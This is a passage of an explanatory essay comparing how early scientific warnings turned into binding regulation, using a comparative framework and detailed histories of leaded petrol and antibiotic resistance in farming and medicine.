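# Why some early scientific warnings lead to binding action and others do not

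## What counts as a warning, and what counts as binding action

An early warning is a public claim by scientists that some activity threatens serious damage, made before the harm is proven or widespread. Governments have responded to such claims at very different speeds. In 1974 a scientific paper warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could deplete the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed a treaty to limit them. Public health researchers objected to the sale of leaded petrol in the 1920s, but regulation didn't begin until about fifty years later. For asbestos, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) dates the first clear and credible warning to 1898. A century later the agency still expected many thousands of Europeans to die over the next fifty years of mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos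 dust. Since 2023 researchers have issued warnings about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the record of earlier warnings now has a practical use.

Ignorance explains only part of the difference. Domingo Jiménez Beltrán, then director of the European Environment Agency, wrote in the preface that a lack of political will seemed to matter even more in these histories than a lack of trusted information. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the will existed for CFCs and not for lead. He also pointed out that the costs of prevention are tangible, come soon and fall on identifiable parties, while the costs of doing nothing are vaguer, later and more widely spread. This helps explain why delay is common, but it was as true of CFCs as of lead, so it cannot explain why the delay lasted thirteen years for CFCs and about fifty for lead.

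### The stages between a warning and a result

*Intergovernmental Institutions* (Mitchell, Underdal and colleagues, 2020), a review of research on environmental cooperation between states, describes a typical sequence. Scientists identify a harmful effect, campaigners and the media spread the finding, and public concern grows. Some governments then call for collective action because acting alone looks inadequate, but states that are less vulnerable and firms that stand to lose oppose them.

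Six stages are enough to compare cases. First, someone proposes a hypothesis about how the activity could do harm. Second, most specialists in the field come to accept the evidence. Third, the hazard reaches the political agenda, meaning ministers or legislators have to take a position on it. The fourth and fifth stages are national law and international agreement, in either order. The sixth is a measured fall in the hazard itself, such as less lead in people's blood or less CFC in the air.

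Real cases do not always follow this order. The ozone negotiators reached agreement before scientists had fully resolved the uncertainties, and Mitchell and colleagues note that Mostafa Tolba, then head of the UN Environment Programme, helped them do so. Scientists may also play little part in the agenda stage. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* (2018) contrasts two European agreements. Swedish and Norwegian scientists helped bring about the 1979 agreement by alerting their governments to acid rain. The 1972 North Sea agreement owed more to the public outcry that followed press coverage of companies dumping toxic waste. Such incidents are called focusing events, which are sudden, visible events that move a known hazard to the top of the agenda.

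A case can also pass one stage and fail at the next. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, found that the UN climate convention of 1992 had only four non-participants (Andorra, the Holy See, Iraq and Somalia) and perfect compliance among its parties. But the convention did not require them to reduce their emissions, and emissions went on rising. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 did set limits for some countries. Canada ratified it and was bound to bring its emissions 6 per cent below their 1990 level in 2008–12, but in 2005 its emissions were about 30 per cent above that target.

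Young (2011), in *Effectiveness of international environmental regimes*, distinguishes an agreement's outputs (the regulations and offices that put it into practice) from its outcomes (changes in what people and firms do), and both from progress on the problem itself. In one data set of 37 cases that Young cites, half of the agreements changed behaviour and 35 per cent played a significant role in solving the problem.

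Even a measured fall leaves open whether the agreement caused it. Young gives a formula for effectiveness that takes this into account:

$$E = \frac{AP - NR}{CO - NR}$$

Here $AP$ is actual performance, $NR$ is what would have happened with no agreement, and $CO$ is the collective optimum, an ideal outcome for the parties as a group. Suppose emissions would have reached 100 with no treaty, the best achievable figure was 20, and the treaty brought them to 60. Then $E = (60-100)/(20-100) = 0.5$. If emissions would have dropped to 60 anyway, $E$ is zero. Nobody observes $NR$, and Young concedes that the formula is hard to apply.

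### Binding and voluntary action

Binding action means a law or treaty that obliges named parties to limit the hazardous activity. Pledges, declarations and research programmes do not count. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title, and ratification as an act by which a state consents to be bound by a treaty. Once a treaty is in force, Article 26 requires its parties to perform it in good faith. According to the Department of Justice Canada, declarations may carry political or moral force, but they are generally non-binding, and states do not sign and ratify them.

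Voluntary climate targets show why it matters whether a commitment is binding. In 1988 a conference in Toronto called for a 20 per cent cut in global carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each pledged to cut their own emissions by that much, and according to Barrett none of them did. Global emissions rose by 32 per cent through 2004.

Young reports that the available evidence does not support the common assumption that legally binding agreements achieve higher compliance, and Canada under Kyoto is one example. High compliance can also be a misleading measure of an agreement's effect, because states tend to accept obligations that suit them. Mitchell and colleagues cite the argument that governments keep "shallow" promises mainly because these require little change. Making an agreement binding may also weaken its content. Kalfagianni and Young (2022), in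 *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements*, describe a choice between binding treaties with weak provisions and informal agreements with stronger ones, which avoid the politics of ratification. Before negotiations on mercury pollution began, China, India and the United States under George W. Bush all preferred a voluntary approach. Powerful states later changed their position, and negotiations on a binding convention began. Kalfagianni and Young attribute this partly to a change in American domestic politics, after which the United States helped to lead the effort, and partly to new information from the UN Environment Programme that led many states to rethink their interests.

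Binding action is a step toward a result but does not guarantee one. It is still worth explaining because it is the point at which a government accepts a duty that others can hold it to.

### Free riding, and when it disappears

Lead from exhaust pipes mostly harms people who live near the traffic. A government that restricts it keeps most of the benefit at home and has inspectors and courts to make refiners comply. Hazards that cross borders lack both advantages, which adds to the difficulty of restricting them. But Young argues that advanced industrial societies often fail at home, while states have cooperated well over the ozone layer, Antarctica and the Rhine. Young therefore doubts the common view that environmental government works fairly well inside countries and badly between them. Leaded petrol is an example of failure at home, since a country could have banned it without any treaty.

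If two countries, A and B, share the same air, each may have reason to keep polluting even though both would benefit from cleaner air. Suppose cutting pollution costs the country that does it 10, and each country's cut is worth 7 to both of them. If only A cuts, A loses 3 and B gains 7. If both cut, each spends 10 and receives 14, so both are better off by 4 than if neither had cut. But whatever B does, A does better by not cutting. It gets 7 instead of 4 if B cuts, and 0 instead of a loss of 3 if B does not. The same is true for B, so neither cuts. Benefiting from another country's cuts without making any is called free riding, and game theorists call a situation with this structure a prisoner's dilemma. A treaty does not automatically solve the problem. As *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* (2021) points out, a country may decline to sign, or may sign and then break its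 promise, and there is no authority above states to stop it.

If the cleaner air is instead worth 12 to each country, A pays 10 to cut and receives 12, so it has reason to cut whatever B does. The same is true for B. Where countries have this unilateral benefit, the free-riding problem goes away.

Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues that by the American government's own reckoning, the benefits of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on CFCs, were so far above its costs that the United States would have gained by taking the required steps alone. In Sunstein's account, Kyoto looked worse to American officials than an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, because some of the most influential estimates showed the United States losing even if every party complied. The same happens in the example above if each country's cut is worth only 4 to each country, since each then spends 10 and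 receives 8 when both cut. Sunstein's claim is about what officials believed when they decided. He does not vouch for the estimates, and notes an argument that they understate the harm from climate change.

Countries seldom all benefit from acting alone. Mitchell and colleagues find that negotiations go worse when upstream states cause a problem that downstream states suffer, because the polluter gains little from stopping. If only some countries restrict an activity, production can also shift to the others and increase emissions there, which Barrett calls trade leakage.

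When a country would not act alone, other parties can try to change what it stands to gain or lose. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, starts from the fact that no third party can enforce environmental treaties, so each party must prefer to join and obey given what the others do. A trade dispute shows how a threat can change a country's behavior. In 2002 the United States imposed tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization ruled against them. Its rules then allowed the European Union to retaliate, and the EU chose politically sensitive goods such as citrus fruit from Florida, a contested state in American presidential elections. The threat was credible enough that President Bush lifted the American tariffs in December 2003, shortly before the European ones were due to begin.

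### Seven features to compare

These arguments and the research on environmental treaties suggest seven features that might distinguish the warnings that led to binding action from those that did not.

1. Evidence that ties harm to cause: how firmly research connects a particular harm to a particular activity. When one team compared two large databases of agreements, Mitchell and colleagues report, shared knowledge went with effectiveness more often than any other variable did.
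2. Cost of substitutes: whether people can get the same benefit without the hazard, and at what price. A substitute is cheap when switching costs little compared with the harm it avoids.
3. Concentration of the industry: whether a few firms or countries make most of the hazardous product. Magraw (2008), in a reply to Sunstein, objects that the comparison of the two treaties gives too little weight to how much broader a set of activities causes climate change.
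4. Unilateral benefit: whether a country gains from limiting the activity even if no other country does.
5. Verifiability: how easily outsiders can tell whether a party is keeping its promise. Oil on the sea, for instance, is easier to observe than chemical pollution.
6. Means of enforcement: what the other parties can do to a country that stays out or cheats. Trade measures, which restrict trade with such countries, are the main example.
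7. Military or strategic value: whether the activity gives a state power over its rivals, so that stopping first looks dangerous. All states then have a stake in whether each one keeps its word, and *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* (2015) traces the importance of independent inspection in disarmament treaties to that shared interest.

The features overlap, and they can change during a dispute. For example, a threat to punish cheating deters nobody if the cheating can't be detected. Firms may also develop a substitute because they expect regulation, so its low price is partly a result of political action and partly a cause of it.

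### Two cautions

Five or six famous cases cannot prove a cause. Seven features, each either present or absent, can combine in 128 ways, and only a handful of those combinations have occurred. Favourable features also tend to occur together. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* (2019) lists what made the ozone problem easier: a harm that people could readily grasp (skin cancer), scientific agreement on causes and solutions, reasonable substitutes, and benefits large enough to justify influential states in acting alone. That case by itself cannot show which of these was decisive. Mitchell, writing about research on which environmental agreements worked better, doubted that case studies or game theory could give a convincing answer. A single case can still provide useful evidence about mechanism, such as a record of what negotiators feared or what a company knew, but it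 is not a controlled comparison.

The other caution is that people mostly remember the warnings that proved right. Most of the cases in the two volumes of *Late lessons* are what the European Environment Agency's second report (2013) calls false negatives, in which a warning existed and nobody took preventive action. The agency also looked for false alarms, warnings that led to regulation but later proved unfounded, and judged them to be few. But historians can find little trace of warnings that scientists raised, tested and dropped. An official in 1925 or 1974 had to choose among warnings without knowing which would prove right. The famous cases are therefore better evidence of how governments treat warnings that turn out to be right than of how likely a new warning is to be right.

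## Leaded petrol, 1922–2021

Tetraethyl lead is a liquid compound that refiners added to petrol to stop engine knock. Knock happens when some of the fuel in a cylinder explodes before the flame from the spark reaches it. It gets worse at higher compression, which limited the power and efficiency of car engines. In December 1921, chemists at General Motors (GM) in Dayton, Ohio, found that adding two to four grams of tetraethyl lead to a gallon of petrol stopped knock, though much of the lead then left through the exhaust. Kovarik (2005) reports in *ETHYL*, a history that draws on company archives, that a penny's worth treated a gallon. Thomas Midgley, who ran the laboratory and later invented CFCs, calculated in 1923 that the additive could earn about $36 million a year.

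### Warnings, deaths and a one-day conference

In October 1922, before leaded petrol went on sale, the chemistry professor William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service of a "serious menace to the public health", because lead dust would probably hang close to the ground on busy streets. The surgeon general, Hugh Cumming, asked GM's chairman, Pierre du Pont, whether the company had looked into the danger. Midgley replied that GM had thought hard about it, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's 2013 report, also quote his assurance that the average street would probably hold too little lead to detect. Needleman took part in the later dispute over lead, so the chapter is not a neutral account, but the letters survive in the US National Archives.

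Sales of leaded petrol began in February 1923. GM paid the federal Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals, on terms that let the makers comment on and approve drafts. Bureau staff wrote "ethyl" instead of "lead" even in internal letters. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, declined to join the work and called GM's funding of it extremely unfortunate.

In August 1924 GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Corporation to market the additive. DuPont, a part-owner of GM, also made it. That October, workers at Standard's new plant in Bayway, New Jersey, began to hallucinate and turn violent, and five died within a week. Others had already died at the DuPont and Dayton plants. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) puts the known deaths at 13 to 15 across the three sites, while Kovarik's figures add up to at least 19. New York City, Philadelphia and New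 Jersey banned sales of leaded petrol. The Bureau of Mines then published its report, which found little danger to the public. Critics objected that the Bureau had tested too few animals for too short a time, in cages too well ventilated for lead dust to collect.

Henderson made his best-known forecast in a speech that *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* dates to 21 April 1925. He said poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use before the public and the government awakens".

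A month later Cumming brought more than a hundred people from industry and public health to a conference in Washington. Frank Howard of Ethyl called the additive an apparent gift of God and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in some experiments. The doctors replied that the makers ought to prove it safe. Alice Hamilton, the leading American authority on lead poisoning, said one could control conditions inside a factory but not across a whole country. Emery Hayhurst of Ohio's health department said that if there were a danger, 27 months of sales should already have produced some poisonings. He was a paid consultant to Ethyl, and a week earlier he had privately agreed with colleagues who wanted the public to stop using lead. The conference lasted less than seven hours. Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of scientists investigated.

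Given seven months, the committee examined 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers and found some damage to red blood cells but no outward signs of lead poisoning. In January 1926 it reported "no good grounds" for a ban, provided that proper regulations controlled distribution and use. Its members warned that longer exposure or wider use might yet cause disease and urged the government to keep studying the question, but the Public Health Service never did. The Public Health Service recommended a maximum of 3 cubic centimetres of tetraethyl lead per gallon, Ethyl agreed at once, and the pressure for binding rules went away.

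The evidence available in 1926 left no doubt that factory workers were in danger, but the danger to the public was inferred from what doctors knew about lead. A seven-month study could not have settled whether small doses did harm over many years.

### The alternative that nobody discussed

Cumming had planned to spend two or three days of the conference on substitutes. The best known was ethyl alcohol, which stopped knock as well as tetraethyl lead did when it made up 10 to 20 per cent of the fuel. Midgley had driven from Dayton to Indianapolis in October 1921 on a blend with 30 per cent alcohol, and praised it to a meeting of engineers. By April 1925 he was telling chemists that tetraethyl lead was the only material available. A Commerce Department report printed the week before the conference listed about two dozen other industrial countries that routinely used alcohol blends.

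It is harder to say whether alcohol was a cheap substitute. Midgley put the price of alcohol from farm waste at two dollars a gallon, while the Ford Motor Company told a member of the committee that it cost 10 to 20 cents. Either way, a motorist needed a penny's worth of lead or a tenth of a tank of alcohol. A fair comparison would also have included the cost of the harm from lead, which nobody had measured. Alcohol did not get a fair test in the market later either, because Ethyl refused to supply its additive to wholesalers who used alcohol in other fuels until it lost an antitrust case in the Supreme Court in 1940.

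### Industry science and its two critics

For the next four decades nearly all research on the additive came from a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati, which Ethyl, DuPont and GM had founded with a gift of $130,000. Its director, Robert Kehoe, was also Ethyl's medical director. According to Kovarik, Kehoe argued that people naturally absorb lead, that the body can cope with it, that lead below a certain threshold does no harm, and that the public's exposure was far below that threshold. Kehoe set the threshold at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood (µg/dL) for adults and 60 for children, based on experiments in which volunteers ate or breathed measured doses of lead, sometimes for years.

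Kehoe's mistake was to treat the lead he found in people as natural. He first compared workers who handled tetraethyl lead with others in the same factory who did not, and found lead in both groups. When critics objected that the whole factory was contaminated, he tested farmers in a remote Mexican village and found lead in them too, but they cooked in and ate from lead-glazed pottery. Comparing two contaminated groups can show only the effect of the extra lead in one of them, not the harm that both have suffered. With no rival laboratory of any size, the mistake stood for decades. A British committee that took advice from Kehoe and Cumming declared leaded petrol safe in 1930, and its use soon spread through Europe.

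The challenge came from Clair Patterson of the California Institute of Technology, who was measuring lead isotopes to work out the age of the Earth and found that lead from the surroundings kept contaminating his samples. He built a laboratory with filtered air and purified chemicals, then measured lead in ancient mummies, deep-sea tuna and dated layers of Greenland ice. In 1965 he argued that the levels Kehoe called "normal" were only typical, and far higher than in people before industry. Needleman's 1998 article puts the increase at 100 times, and his later chapter with Gee puts it at about 600 times. Kehoe was asked to review Patterson's paper and recommended publishing it so that other scientists could demolish it.

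At Senate hearings in 1966, Patterson said that harm from lead rises continuously with dose, with no threshold. By then he had refused research money from Ethyl. He lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute, and some of his university's trustees tried to have him dismissed, but he kept his post. The National Academy of Sciences left him off its first panel on airborne lead, whose consultants included Kehoe and employees of DuPont and Ethyl. It gave him a place on its second panel, which reported in 1980. Later measurements confirmed his main findings.

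Patterson had shown how much lead people carried, but not how it affected them. Needleman, a psychiatrist, studied its effects using children's milk teeth, which store lead for years and so record past exposure better than a blood sample does. His team collected teeth from about 2,500 schoolchildren and compared their lead content with school performance and intelligence, allowing for differences in social background. The study, published in 1979, found that children with more lead in their teeth did worse on every measure of school performance and scored about five IQ points lower. The industry called this gap small, but across a whole population a shift of that size roughly doubles the number of children with severe impairments and halves the number who are exceptionally gifted.

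In 1982 a scientist working with the lead industry accused Needleman of manipulating his data, but an advisory council of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) dismissed the charge. A law firm representing Ethyl prompted a further inquiry in 1991 by the National Institutes of Health, which upheld Needleman's methods and conclusions.

### How the United States got rid of lead

The Clean Air Act of 1970 made leaded petrol dispensable, though for reasons that had little to do with lead poisoning. It required car makers to cut emissions of carbon monoxide, unburned fuel and nitrogen oxides by 90 per cent. GM chose to do this with catalytic converters, which sit in the exhaust and use platinum to turn these gases into less harmful ones. Lead ruins the platinum, so the EPA required petrol for cars with converters to be almost free of lead.

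GM could make this choice because it and Standard Oil had sold Ethyl in 1962, so it no longer profited from the additive. In the 1920s the industry's concentration had hindered regulation, since three linked companies made the product, paid for the research and could jointly tell the government that there was no alternative. In the 1970s the support of one large company helped to remove leaded petrol. DuPont still made the additive and continued to oppose its removal. Needleman recalled a DuPont employee explaining over dinner that the firm would not spend $100 million on a safer one, because its economists expected petrol sales to level off.

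Converters alone would have removed the lead slowly, as old cars wore out. EPA health officials wanted a second rule that cut lead in all petrol, partly for speed and partly in case someone invented a converter that tolerated lead. Kenneth Bridbord and David Hanson, two recruits in their first jobs, did much of the drafting. In *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (2009), they recall that even the federal health department opposed them, and that its secretary wrote that there was "no firm evidence" of harm to the general public. The 1973 oil embargo made their task harder. An industry advertisement claimed that the change would waste a million barrels of oil a day, while the EPA estimated 30,000.

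The two men deliberately relied on newer studies of lead in roadside dust and in children's blood rather than on Patterson's work. His results were hard to convert into a limit on lead per gallon, and the industry had attacked him for so long that relying on him might have allowed a court challenge to overturn the rule. After an environmental group sued to force a decision, the EPA issued the rule in December 1973. The rule was meant to cut average lead content from 2.2 grams per gallon to 1.7 in 1975 and 0.5 in 1979.

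Ethyl, DuPont and others challenged the rule in court, and in January 1975 two of three appeal judges struck it down. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), they required the EPA to show that car exhaust added a measurable amount of lead to the body, and that this amount by itself was a significant hazard to a substantial part of the public. Few early warnings could pass such a test. The full court reversed the decision by a close vote in March 1976. It held that a law against emissions that "will endanger" health allowed the agency to act before anyone had proved actual harm, and to consider lead from petrol together with lead from other sources. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

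Needleman's tooth study appeared three years later, so binding action came before the best evidence of harm to children. That evidence mattered more for the later, stricter limits.

The EPA made the decisive cut in 1985, lowering the lead limit for leaded petrol from 1.10 grams per gallon to 0.50 in July and 0.10 the following January. *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*, by EPA economists Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues (1985), estimated the cost by running a computer model of American refineries under the old and new limits and taking the difference. Its estimates for 1986 were as follows.

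| Item | Millions of 1983 dollars |
|---|---|
| Children's health and schooling | 600 |
| Adult blood pressure | 5,897 |
| Less pollution from damaged converters | 222 |
| Lower vehicle maintenance | 914 |
| Better fuel economy | 187 |
| Total benefits | 7,821 |
| Extra refining cost | 608 |
| Net benefits | 7,213 |

Three-quarters of the estimated benefit depended on new research on blood pressure, which the EPA did not rely on because other scientists had not had time to review it. Without that research, the net benefit was still $1,316 million. Lead corrodes exhausts and spark plugs, and the maintenance savings from reducing it were alone greater than the refining cost. The estimated benefit for children included only savings on medical care and extra teaching for those whose blood lead would otherwise have exceeded 25 µg/dL, an estimated 172,000 children in 1986. It excluded lasting damage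 to their intelligence.

A ban on the remaining leaded petrol for road vehicles took effect in January 1996. The average American child's blood lead fell from 13.7 µg/dL in 1976 to 3.2 in 1991 and 2.0 in 2000. Manufacturers also took lead out of food cans and house paint in these years, so petrol did not account for the whole fall. But Schwartz and colleagues had found that blood lead rose and fell with the amount of lead used in petrol, including each summer, when people drove more and both rose. They also found that petrol supplied about half of the lead in American blood during the 1970s.

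### Europe and the last countries

West Germany moved faster than the United States, limiting lead to 0.4 grams per litre in 1972 and 0.15 in 1976. Britain, home to Europe's largest factory for lead additives, planned a slower reduction and then postponed it. The European Community intervened because different national limits hindered refiners' sales across borders. Its 1978 directive set a ceiling of 0.4 grams but forbade members to set limits below 0.15, so none could require lead-free petrol on its own.

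Two separate campaigns removed that obstacle. In Britain, a group called CLEAR made children's health an election issue, and in April 1983 the government accepted a royal commission's call for lead-free petrol within half an hour of its publication. In Germany, the public was alarmed about dying forests. Nitrogen oxides were partly to blame, and cutting them required catalytic converters, which in turn required unleaded petrol. Nigel Haigh, writing in Needleman and Gee's chapter, calls the timing pure chance and doubts that either concern alone would have produced the 1985 directive so quickly. The directive required every member state to have unleaded petrol on sale by October 1989. Germany also taxed unleaded petrol less, which made it the cheaper fuel from 1986.

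Most of the fall in lead emissions from European roads came before the Aarhus Protocol of 1998, a European agreement on heavy metals. Needleman and Gee credit the protocol with starting the phase-out in Europe, but in the same chapter they also report that emissions had already fallen from 119,000 tonnes in 1975 to 19,500 in 1995. The protocol may have hastened the end of leaded petrol in countries that lagged behind.

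Poorer countries switched later still, although the World Bank estimated in 1996 that the savings in health care would be more than ten times the cost. From 2002 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) hosted a partnership of governments, oil companies and campaign groups that helped them switch. Its members hoped to finish by the end of 2008. Most of Africa had stopped using leaded petrol by 2006 and most of Asia and the Pacific by 2007, according to Fuels & Lubes' *UNEP partnership announces end of lead use in gasoline*, but a few countries held out. In 2010 two former executives of Octel, the British manufacturer, were convicted of bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep buying the additive.

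The partnership had no power to compel anyone. Because the harm from leaded petrol fell mostly in the country that used it, national laws could prevent most of it without a world treaty. Governments still did not act quickly, because the companies that stood to lose were also based in those countries or had money to spend there. Algeria was the last country to stop using leaded petrol, when its stocks ran out in July 2021, almost 99 years after Clark's letter.

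## Antibiotic resistance, 1945–2026

Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, gave the first famous warning about antibiotics. In June 1945, four years after doctors began treating patients with the drug, he told the *New York Times* that misuse could leave microbes "educated to resist penicillin". In his Nobel lecture that December, quoted in ReAct's *The discovery of antibiotics*, he said it was not difficult to make microbes resistant in the laboratory by giving them too little penicillin to kill them, and that the same had occasionally happened in the body. He feared that people would one day buy the drug in shops and take too small a dose.

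Specialists accepted the warning about antibiotic resistance much sooner than the one about leaded petrol. According to the European Environment Agency, the medical, veterinary and pharmaceutical press all acknowledged the problem by the early 1950s. Yet no treaty limits antibiotic use today. The clearest binding rules cover only the use of antibiotics to make farm animals grow faster.

### How use breeds resistance, and who pays

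Any use of an antibiotic, not only underdosing, favours the bacteria that can survive it. Suppose a patient carries a million bacteria, one of them resistant through a chance mutation, and a course of treatment kills 99.9 per cent of the rest. About a thousand ordinary bacteria survive alongside the resistant one. If the survivors all multiply at the same rate until there are a million again, about a thousand will be resistant. After a second course, about half the survivors will be resistant.

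Until the 1960s, scientists thought that a bacterium could pass resistance only to its descendants. They then found that resistance genes also move between bacteria, even of different species, on mobile pieces of DNA. A harmless bacterium in a pig's gut can therefore pass resistance to one that makes people ill.

A patient who takes an antibiotic gets most of the benefit and suffers very little of the harm from the resistance it promotes. If a course is worth 10 to the patient and does harm worth 0.001 to each of 20,000 other people, the patient gains 10 and the others lose 20 in total. Farmers face the same incentive, and so do countries, which can benefit from each other's restraint without limiting their own use because resistant bacteria travel with people and food. But many courses are worth far more than 10. Nobody proposes to withhold antibiotics from a child with a blood infection,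 so any rule has to separate necessary from unnecessary use, and often only the doctor or vet treating the case can tell the difference.

### The Swann report

Growth promotion looked like the easiest use of antibiotics to give up. In the late 1940s researchers fed chickens the waste from tetracycline production as a source of vitamin B12. The birds grew faster than expected because of antibiotic left in the waste. Farmers began mixing low doses of antibiotics into feed for long periods. They could buy these products over the counter, even though most antibiotics for treating sick animals required a prescription.

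In the 1960s, salmonella that resisted several drugs was spreading through food in Britain, and in 1968 the government appointed an independent committee under Michael Swann to look into it. The committee reported in 1969 that the evidence on transferable resistance was "a sufficiently sound basis for action". It advised that farmers should be able to buy a feed antibiotic without a prescription only if the drug

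- made an economic difference to British livestock farming,
- had little or no use in treating people or animals, and
- would not breed strains that resisted prescribed antibiotics.

The committee also wanted a single permanent body to oversee every use of antibiotics, in people, animals and food.

Drug companies and farmers objected, but Britain and later the European Community adopted most of the main recommendations. The new rules restricted sales without a prescription, but vets could still prescribe the same drugs in feed to prevent disease. In 1975 the Community approved tylosin as a growth promoter, although Swann had recommended making it prescription-only. Another growth promoter, avoparcin, seemed to meet the second condition because doctors did not use it. But it is closely related to vancomycin, which hospitals were starting to use around the same time, and bacteria that resist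 one can resist the other. Swann's third condition should have ruled avoparcin out, but Britain never gave the permanent body its full powers or set up studies to monitor resistance.

The science was also still in dispute. In 1988 J. R. Walton argued in the *Veterinary Record* that doses too low to stop bacteria growing could not select resistant strains, and that Swann had therefore been wrong. Studies in the 1990s showed that Walton was mistaken.

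### From the Swedish ban to the European one

In Sweden, the farmers' own federation requested a ban on feed antibiotics in 1984. A working group of the country's Board of Agriculture had judged the risk of resistance negligible in 1977, but farmers worried that they would lose consumers' trust if they kept using the drugs in feed. From January 1986, the law allowed antibiotics for animals only as treatment and on a vet's prescription, and total use fell from about 50 tonnes in 1985 to about 20 in 1996.

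When Sweden joined the European Union, it won only a temporary exemption from rules permitting antibiotic growth promoters, and it appointed a commission to review the evidence for its ban. The commission's 1997 report listed a chain of 17 causal steps that researchers would have to study to establish the size of the risk. The commission estimated that this would take at least five to ten years and would have to be repeated for every resistance gene and every drug. American judges had at first demanded similar proof before allowing limits on lead in petrol. The Swedish commission reasoned that doing nothing was also a decision, and recommended caution rather than demanding such proof.

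Denmark had more specific evidence. In 1995 researchers reported that pigs and poultry carried enterococci, common gut bacteria, that resisted both avoparcin and vancomycin. They also found that the resistance was transferable and that the bacteria could reach people through food. Danish farmers and feed companies agreed in March to stop using avoparcin, and the government banned it in May. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition wanted further evidence, but the European Commission proposed a temporary ban, which took effect in April 1997.

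In December 1998 the EU's agriculture ministers voted to ban four more growth promoters, including tylosin and virginiamycin, from July 1999. Pfizer, which made virginiamycin, challenged the ban in court. In 2002 the European Court of First Instance upheld the ban and accepted that regulators could act before the science was certain. The last four antibiotic growth promoters lost their authorisation on 1 January 2006. In the United States, farmers could use medically important antibiotics to promote growth until 2017.

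Lars-Erik Edqvist and Knud Børge Pedersen, who wrote the agency's chapter on growth promoters, strongly support the bans but concede that antibiotic use in human medicine contributes more to resistance in people.

### What happened on Danish farms

Danish farmers stopped using all growth promoters between 1998 and the end of 1999, six years before the EU banned the last of them. The national surveillance programme, DANMAP, recorded how much farmers used before and after.

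| Antibiotics used in Danish food animals (tonnes) | 1994 | 1996 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth promotion | 116 | 106 | 0 |
| Treatment | 90 | 48 | 94 |
| Total | 206 | 154 | 94 |

The ban on growth promoters probably caused some of the increase in antibiotic treatment after 1996, but comparing 2001 with 1996 alone exaggerates the increase. Treatment doses nearly doubled over that period, and opponents of the ban took this as proof that animals fell ill without growth promoters. Newly weaned piglets did suffer more diarrhoea for a time. But treatment was unusually low in 1996 because Denmark had just limited the profit vets could make from selling drugs. Farmers used almost as much antibiotic for treatment in 1994, when growth promoters were in full use, as in 2001.

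Resistance fell steeply in bacteria from Danish chickens after the avoparcin ban. In 1995 about 73 per cent of samples of one enterococcus species resisted vancomycin-type drugs, and by 2000 about 6 per cent did. In pigs the share stayed near 20 per cent for several years after the ban. The genes for resistance to avoparcin and tylosin were on the same piece of DNA, so tylosin use kept selecting for both. The share fell to about 6 per cent once farmers stopped using tylosin too. A benefit to patients is harder to show, because vancomycin-resistant infections were rare in Danish hospitals even before the ban.

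Farm output suffered no lasting damage. Danish farmers produced about 18 million pigs in 1992 and 27 million in 2008, while antibiotic use per kilogram of pig roughly halved. Better hygiene, later weaning and changes in feed did much of what the drugs had done. These changes were thus a cheap substitute for growth promoters, and Denmark could gain from a ban even while its neighbours kept using the drugs.

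### Counting the deaths

WHO's *Draft updated global action plan on antimicrobial resistance 2026–2036* (2026) states that resistant bacteria directly caused an estimated 1.14 million deaths in 2021 and were associated with 4.7 million. The estimates come from the Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance (GRAM) project, which combined hospital, laboratory and death records from many countries and used statistical models to fill gaps in the data.

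The two figures measure different things. Suppose half of all infections with some bacterium are resistant, and resistance raises the risk of death by half. For every 50 people who die of non-resistant infections, 75 die of resistant ones. All 75 deaths are associated with resistance, but resistance caused only 25 of them, because 50 of those people would have died even if their infections had not been resistant.

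GRAM gives 95 per cent uncertainty ranges of 1.00 to 1.28 million for the smaller figure and 4.23 to 5.19 million for the larger. The true uncertainty is probably wider because, as MSF's *Draft updated global action plan on antimicrobial resistance* (2026) points out, a shortage of laboratories leaves the hardest-hit places under-represented in the data. GRAM estimates that resistance caused 1.06 million deaths in 1990, only slightly fewer than in 2021. Over that period, deaths among children under five more than halved, while deaths among people over 70 rose by more than 80 per cent. GRAM forecasts that resistance will cause about 39 million deaths between 2025 and 2050.

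These figures gave governments a baseline for a target, but they have had less effect on budgets. In 2024 only 10 per cent of countries reported setting aside domestic money for their national plans against resistance.

### What governments have agreed

In 2015 the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states, adopted a global action plan and asked each country to write its own. More than 170 have done so. A UN declaration in 2016 brought the subject to heads of government but set no numerical targets. A second declaration, in September 2024, set a target of cutting deaths associated with resistance by 10 per cent by 2030. Better sanitation and vaccination could achieve much of that without any fall in unnecessary prescribing. Governments also promised in the 2024 declaration to reduce antibiotic use in farming, but negotiators removed a 30 per cent target that was in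 an early draft.

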